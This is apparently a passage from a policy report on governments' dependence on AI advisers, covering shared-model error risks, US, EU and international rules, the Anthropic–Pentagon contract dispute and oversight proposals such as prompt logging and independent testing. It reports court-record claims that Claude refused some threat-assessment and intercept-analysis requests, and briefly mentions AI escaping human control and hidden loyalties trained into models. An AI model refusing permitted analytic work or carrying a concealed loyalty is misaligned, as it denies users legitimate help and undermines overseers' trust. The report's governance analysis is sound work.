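Decisions can also become concentrated across borders if many governments take advice from the same few models. Suppose 20 governments each have an AI adviser that misreads a particular kind of crisis 5 per cent of the time. If the advisers err independently, one government on average gets it wrong, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million. If all 20 use the same model and it gives them all the same reading, there is a 5 per cent chance that all of them are wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same, but when the shared model is wrong, no government has a well-informed ally among the other 19 to object.

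Sharing a model matters just as much between two rivals. If each adviser misreads a crisis 5% of the time, both rivals would misread it once in 400 cases (0.05²) with independent advisers, and once in 20 with a shared model. But two enemies who use the same model might understand each other's signals better, since each could ask it how the other was likely to read a warning. Each could also ask what the model would advise the other side to do, which would help a government whether it wanted to calm its rival or surprise it.

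The concern that several governments using the same AI model could make the same strategic mistake still rests mostly on reasoning, and there is no public record of this happening. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues include dependence on shared models among the risks that existing rules give governments few tools to assess, and they recommend that governments buy from a wider range of suppliers.

Some evidence also suggests that errors would coincide less often than the simple example assumes. The models in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark often contradicted themselves, so two foreign ministries using the same model could get different advice. But this random variation does not protect them from a shared bias. If a model gives too much weight to the status quo, as AI forecasters may, all its users are likely to miss the same unprecedented event.

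Buying AI models from different companies may not reduce the risk of error much, because the models' mistakes probably overlap. A government can learn more about that overlap by testing several models on its own past crises and counting how often they fail on the same ones than by looking at how many suppliers it has.

### Altman's scenario

At a Federal Reserve conference in Washington on 22 July 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman named three broad risks: people misusing very powerful AI, AI escaping human control, and society depending on AI so much that human and even government decision-making decays (Lichtenberg 2025, *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*). *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has life-altering potential* (Gross 2025) reports that the third risk concerned him most.

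In this scenario, AI models become too good to ignore, and decisions shift to them without any human plot or AI rebellion. An opinion column in The Washington Times (2025) quotes Altman asking what happens if the president "cannot do better than following" the recommendation of a future ChatGPT. Following it might be the right choice each time, he said, but society would still have handed over a significant part of its decision-making to a system it did not understand.

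Suppose a president faces a series of yes-or-no decisions. He would be right 70 per cent of the time on his own, and the model is right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. They disagree on 34 per cent of the decisions, and the model is right in 79 per cent of those. Unless he can tell when the model is wrong, he does best by always following it. After some years he and his staff may lose practice, as Canter fears staff officers will. If his accuracy drops to 60 per cent, the model is right in 86 per cent of their disagreements, which gives him more reason to follow it.

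The example assumes that every decision has a correct answer, but choices about aims do not have one. A president who could not beat the model's forecasts could still reject the aims built into its advice, as long as he noticed them. He could also keep control by learning where the model is weak. If it is right only half the time about his own army, because it learns from officers' reports, then his own judgement, which is right 70 per cent of the time, is more reliable on that subject.

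No public evidence shows a head of government relying only on chatbots for first opinions. The columnist Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, an American advocacy group, treats Ulf Kristersson's use of chatbots as an early case of outsourced decision-making. That goes too far, since Kristersson said he used them for second opinions. His critics objected that they had not voted for ChatGPT, but that objection would be stronger against a leader who did rely on chatbots alone for first opinions.

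Altman's evidence was also milder than the scenario. He described young people who rely too heavily on ChatGPT for emotional decisions, and said that living as an AI directs would feel "bad and dangerous" even if its advice were excellent. He has a commercial interest in people believing that his product may outperform a president. At the same event he urged governments to embrace AI, and within weeks OpenAI was offering federal agencies its business version of ChatGPT for a dollar for the next year. His commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it makes his June 2026 warning to G7 leaders more striking: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

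Elections would offer less protection than usual against this kind of dependence. Voters can replace a president who follows bad advice, but if both candidates would consult the same model and neither could do better without it, decisions on many subjects would be much the same whoever won. Kendal concludes that power would then lie with the companies and engineers who design the systems, but the aides who write the questions and choose the documents for the model would also have a share, and in an autocracy they might have most of it.

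A government could check how dependent it has become on its AI adviser by occasionally making a decision without it. Ministers and staff would work through a real but minor problem on their own, record their choice, and only then look at the model's recommendation. If they could no longer produce a usable plan in time, they would learn that they had lost the ability to overrule the system before a crisis in which it was wrong or somebody had switched it off.

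## Rules for state use of AI advice, and who enforces them

Almost no law or agreement in force in December 2026 requires a government to test whether it could still make decisions without its AI adviser, or even to record what the adviser recommended. Existing rules mostly cover weapons, surveillance, purchasing or nuclear missile launches. A leader who asks a model whether to go to war and then gives the order himself would break hardly any of them.

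### American rules

The United States briefly restricted how national security agencies could use AI advice. In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSM-25. An accompanying framework barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers. It also required them to keep a human involved in actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Because it included "informing," this requirement covered advice given before an order.

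President Donald Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. NSPM-11 applies to every national-security use of AI, so it covers advice, and it requires systems to be reliable and controllable. But none of its public provisions deals with how a leader uses a recommendation. It forbids agencies to use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and it holds commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting those obligations. A general who adopted a disastrous plan because a model recommended it would not obviously have breached any of them.

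NSPM-11 also left much of the detail for later, including a policy on governing AI in national-security systems, standard testing methods and a classified annex. A rule on labelling AI-written intelligence might have survived in the annex without outsiders knowing. Nobody can sue the government for ignoring NSPM-11 because, under its final section, it creates no enforceable rights.

Observers disagree about whether US policy on AI is loosening. The American privacy group EPIC treats NSPM-11 as a loosening in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) groups the memorandum with an executive order on AI security from a few days earlier and sees the administration as having become more careful. EPIC has the better case on AI advice, because the memorandum's public text contains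 no equivalent of the 2024 warning to readers.

In its AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, ordered work on AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.) The memo's rules on AI advice are mainly meant to speed up its use. Suppliers should be able to put their latest models into service within 30 days of public release, and a monthly board may waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

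The memo also asserts that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't quite do what people intend. That may well be true of software that schedules aircraft repairs, but it is much harder to defend for a model that advises on nuclear threats, because GPT-5.2's behaviour changed sharply in Payne's simulated crises when there was a deadline.

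The White House budget office has come closest to setting a standard for the quality of AI advice. Its memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires the language models that departments buy to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty when the information is incomplete or contradictory. National-security systems are exempt, although the memo encourages agencies to extend the requirement to them. The standard would therefore cover a Commerce Department chatbot's paper on steel tariffs but not a classified system's paper on attacking Iran. The requirement lapses in December 2027 unless the office renews it.

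The memo's other principle, ideological neutrality, has an exception for judgements that the user prompts, so a model that adopts the politics implied by a minister's question might still comply. But agencies may ask vendors whether they changed a model to satisfy a foreign government's regulations, which could help expose the kind of censorship found in Chinese models. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

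Congress has done less. Its defence act for 2025 states as policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but this covers the order, not the advice behind it. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and protect human skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Protecting skills would address the loss of practice that makes a staff dependent on its software, but neither bill had passed by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

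### European law and records of ministers' chats

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it does not cover a general staff's planning software. It would probably cover an AI cabinet adviser that handled both defence and pensions, but this would change little, because the act places its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses such as policing, border control and hiring, and advising ministers on policy is not on the list. For the same reason, the act would barely regulate AI advice about war even if member states gave up the military exclusion.

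Public-records laws are more useful, although legislators wrote most of them before chatbots existed. Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers recorded information about official business, even in a private account. New Scientist used it to obtain Peter Kyle's prompts. But the act has exemptions for policy-making and national security, and a government can reject requests as vexatious. If a prime minister consulted a chatbot about a decision on war, these exemptions would probably keep the prompts secret for years.

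American officials who conduct official business from a private account have to copy the messages into government files within 20 days. The law defines those messages as communication between individuals, and a chatbot is not an individual, so the rule may not cover chats with one. The general definition of a federal record is broader, and a court might still count the chats as records. A short amendment could settle the question by making any prompt about official business an official record, whoever owns the account.

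### International agreements

No treaty governs AI advice to leaders, and none of the texts that come closest is legally binding.

| Text | What it covers | Does it cover advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2024 | Military AI in general | Yes, in broad terms |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | AI in nuclear command and communications | Partly |
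| Declaration at the A Coruña summit on responsible military AI, February 2026 | Military AI in general | Yes, in broad terms |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | AI risks and incidents | Unclear |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Military decisions and major operations | Possibly |

In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. A president who launched missiles because a model told him an attack was coming would still meet this requirement. The Soviet VRYAN system would have met it too, since the Politburo reportedly received a number from it and kept the decision for itself.

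The broader texts have less support from the countries that matter most. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI, which few governments would dispute. Most nuclear-armed states declined to support the 2025 resolution on nuclear command. At A Coruña in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, but the United States and China did not.

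Washington and Beijing have preferred to deal with each other directly. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the U.S. statement uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

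The United States and China have not said publicly what counts as an incident under their planned AI incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent's break-in to computers in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Bad advice is unlikely to meet either test. If a model's advice wrongly convinced a general that the other side was about to attack, the software would appear to be working normally, and the general would be unlikely to report it to the other side.

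The talks went a little further in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

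This would extend the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to conventional war. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included it. The two presidents and Vladimir Putin stated in writing that week that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Since they could agree on written wording about war, the lack of any on AI suggests that the understanding is still loose.

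"Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers an officer who approves a machine's plan in ten seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Even a precise limit would be hard to verify, because the satellite images used to count missile silos can't show whether a Chinese or American commander thought for himself.

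### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit what a government does with AI. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September, the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from the company's court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

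The January memo then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts within 180 days. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, demanded that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accept such a term by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

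Neither of Anthropic's two limits concerned strategic advice, so Claude could have drafted a plan to invade a country without breaching them. But the Pentagon also complained about Claude's advisory work. According to the PJ Media opinion piece *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Such refusals would be a real problem for an analyst who needs help reading an intercept that mentions a bombing.

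OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's deadline passed. The terms OpenAI published let the Pentagon use its system for all lawful purposes. However, the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control, or make other high-stakes decisions that those rules reserve for a person. After public criticism, OpenAI said that it and the Pentagon had added explicit language against domestic surveillance of Americans.

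These terms resemble Anthropic's limits, but the one on weapons depends on rules that the Pentagon partly writes. NSPM-11 has since ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons. If the revised directive required human control in fewer cases, OpenAI's limit would cover fewer cases too. The contract also leaves advice unrestricted, because a model that only recommends a war has not taken over the decision.

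On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk". As a result, the department removed Claude and barred contractors from using it on department work. Anthropic received notices under two statutes and challenged them in two courts.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic in a case over its designation as a supply chain risk. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called the designation unlawful retaliation. The statute in the case concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Lin found that the government had no articulable basis to believe Anthropic would sabotage its model, and that it had wanted to make a public example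 of the company for criticising the government.

A federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one on 25 September that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The statute in that case covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk.

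The two courts interpreted different laws, so the California injunction remains in force and the Pentagon may still exclude Claude under the other statute (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

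According to Mondaq, the judges in the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain the department's operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. By that reasoning, the department could perhaps also treat an AI adviser's trained tendency to discourage escalation as a risk. Developers who want military contracts would then have a reason to train that tendency out of their models.

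NSPM-11, issued while the cases were still in court, supports the Pentagon's position. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on the rush to adopt AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

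### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that voters elect the president and Congress, not Amodei. If all the leading developers imposed the same limit, a few private firms would have a veto over part of the country's defence policy. Commanders also need to know before an operation whether the software will do its job, and a company that refuses one lawful task may later refuse another.

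Opponents of unrestricted use argue that "lawful" is a weak limit when the government that wants the tool also interprets the law, often in secret. The law may also lag behind the technology. For example, officials might lawfully buy large amounts of commercial data about citizens that they could never have analysed by hand but can analyse with AI. A supplier's refusal is then one of the few checks from outside the executive. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that several former officials, including Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing, which suggests they see no conflict between such limits and national security.

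Both arguments are partly right. An elected government should not need a company's permission to defend the country, but it can usually buy from another company instead, as the Pentagon did at once. Barring contractors from using Claude goes further and needs a stronger justification. The worry that Claude might fail inside a contractor's system is plausible when it runs part of an operation, but much weaker when it drafts memos, because the user sees a refusal immediately and can switch to another model. Congress could take the decision away from both Hegseth and Amodei by writing rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law.

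In an autocracy, a contract for "any lawful use" restricts nothing, because the ruler makes the law.

### Developers' terms and authoritarian governments

The American developers Anthropic and OpenAI keep some governments off their services by not offering their models in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere whose majority owners are based in countries such as China. These restrictions follow American security policy more than the form of government. Both companies offer their models in the UAE, which is not a democracy, and OpenAI made the UAE the first partner in a programme that it promotes as spreading "democratic AI".

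Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, tells it to refuse to help anyone seize or keep power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This clearly covers advice, since helping to plan a coup mostly means giving advice. The rule is harder to apply to a ruler who is already in power, because his request for a tariff schedule or a plan to defend an island looks like any other government's. Anthropic also says that the constitution doesn't fully cover some of its specialised models.

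To enforce these terms, a developer has to know who is using its service. OpenAI has banned accounts that it suspected of links to Chinese government bodies after their users asked for help designing tools to monitor social media. It could detect these requests because the conversations took place on its own computers. A developer would find it much harder to detect a ruler's aide who used a foreign intermediary and asked only for balanced briefings on neighbouring countries.

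Companies lose most of this control when they release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one into a tool for military intelligence. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it could not take the model back or see what the researchers asked it. A government can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals. Restrictions on the companies' own services therefore deprive an autocrat only of whatever advantage those services have over the best open-weight models.

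### Testing the proposals

Better rules would have to target specific failures. The table compares six proposals by the failure each addresses, who could enforce it where no court or legislature can, and whether a ruler would want it out of self-interest.

| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Possible enforcer in an autocracy | Would a ruler want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log prompts and answers | Aides who reword questions or hide answers | The ruler's own office | For his aides, not for himself |
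| Independent testing | Inaccurate, flattering or censored advice | The ruler, or foreign testers he admits | Yes, mainly on foreign affairs |
| Separate models for advice and challenge | The same false premise in every option | The ruler | Quite possibly |
| A named person responsible | Nobody answers for accepting bad advice | The ruler | Yes, but it could make advice worse |
| Access for the legislature | No criticism from outside the leader's circle | Powerful colleagues, if he has any | Rarely |
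| No systems loyal to one person | Use of AI to seize or abuse power | A foreign supplier, up to a point | Only against his rivals |

Logging is the cheapest of these. It exposes an aide who asks the same question until he gets the answer he wants, because every attempt stays on file. Inspectors could read just a sample of the sessions. If an aide does this in 40 sessions a year, an inspector who reads a random 5 per cent of all sessions has an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The log must include the documents that the aide gave the model, since a slanted briefing paper can distort an answer as much as a slanted question can. Someone the aide doesn't control must keep the log.

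However, a minister who expects his logged prompts to appear in a newspaper may stop asking the naive questions he most needs to ask, or ask them on a private phone. Governments could reduce this risk by letting an inspector see the logs immediately but sealing them from the public for a fixed number of years. An autocrat would happily log his aides' questions but would be less willing to log his own, because the record could become evidence against him if he lost power.

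Independent testing addresses more failures than any other proposal, provided the testers really are independent. In *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* (forumai), the political economist Andy Hall argues that testers should answer to neither the developers nor the government, because both have an interest in the result. Hall advises a company building a testing service of this kind, but his reasoning is sound.

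The Pentagon's rush to adopt new models makes them harder to test. If it adopts them within 30 days of release, a forecasting test whose questions take 90 days to resolve may finish after a newer model has replaced the one being tested. Staff could keep an older, tested model for strategic advice and use the newest one for routine work. They would lose some capability but would know the older model's error rate.

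An autocrat's testers would have the same reasons as his generals to hide bad results. He could bypass them by asking about things he has secretly checked. Saddam Hussein could have sent a trusted driver to start ten of the repainted vehicles, then asked his officials and his software how many worked. A ruler who wants to know can do this without an independent institution. A foreign tester would be better at finding general weaknesses, but a ruler would be reluctant to reveal his real questions to a foreigner.

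Having one model advise and another attack the advice would also suit many rulers, as rival secret services do. The arrangement fails if the same aide writes both models' instructions, because he can make the challenger as weak as he likes. In Arden's dispute over the river, a challenger told to find flaws in three plans for forcing the river open might have found dozens without addressing whether Belmar would ever yield. A government could require that a separate office instruct the challenger, and that the leader receive the challenger's objections unedited before he orders the use of force.

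Governments like to name a responsible official, perhaps because it requires little of them. But the rule could encourage the official to follow the software even when he thinks it is wrong, unless he has some protection and there is a separate way to check the advice. The Russian report on AI in strategic policy also recommends such a check.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the model is wrong. If he overrules it and it was right, the ruler punishes him severely, with a penalty of 10. If he follows it and it was wrong, he can partly blame the software, and the penalty is only 2. Overruling the model has an expected penalty of 4 (0.4 × 10) and following it has an expected penalty of 1.2 (0.6 × 2), so he follows advice that he thinks is probably bad. The ruler could fix this by judging the official's reasons instead of the result, but people find that difficult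 even in experiments where nothing is at stake.

Making a named official responsible works better in a democracy, where he can explain his reasons to a committee or a court and will usually lose nothing worse than his job. It would work better still if the legislature could see what the model had recommended. A few senior members of Congress already receive briefings on covert operations, and the same group could see the question, the answer and the challenger's objections. They could then ask whether a differently worded question would have produced another recommendation. Presidents would object, with some justification, that leaders need private advice. Showing the group these records only after the decision, within a fixed period, would protect some of that privacy, but it would be too late to stop a war.

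Legislatures in autocracies rarely get to question the ruler, but his colleagues sometimes can. VRYAN's scores reportedly went to the Soviet Politburo as a group, so others besides the general secretary knew them. Members of a collective leadership have good reason to demand the same access to an AI adviser as the leader has, because a leader who alone controls it can present its answers however he likes. Xi has removed so many senior officers that few people on China's Central Military Commission could make such a demand.

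A rule limiting AI systems loyal to one person would be the hardest to write, even in a democracy. NSPM-11 requires its planned update on autonomous weapons to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. It defines that chain as the people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". The president is at the top, and his lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful. A stricter rule would require the system's standing instructions to put the law above any individual, and would let a court or legislative committee inspect them. It would also need checks on how the developer trained the model, since a hidden loyalty would not appear in the instructions.

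An autocrat would readily apply this rule to his subordinates but exempt his own system. He has good reason to forbid a defence minister or security chief from keeping a system that serves that official's interests, and he could send inspectors to look for one. A foreign supplier could refuse to build a system loyal to him personally, or cut off a service he was using that way, but he could still have his own engineers adapt an open-weight model.
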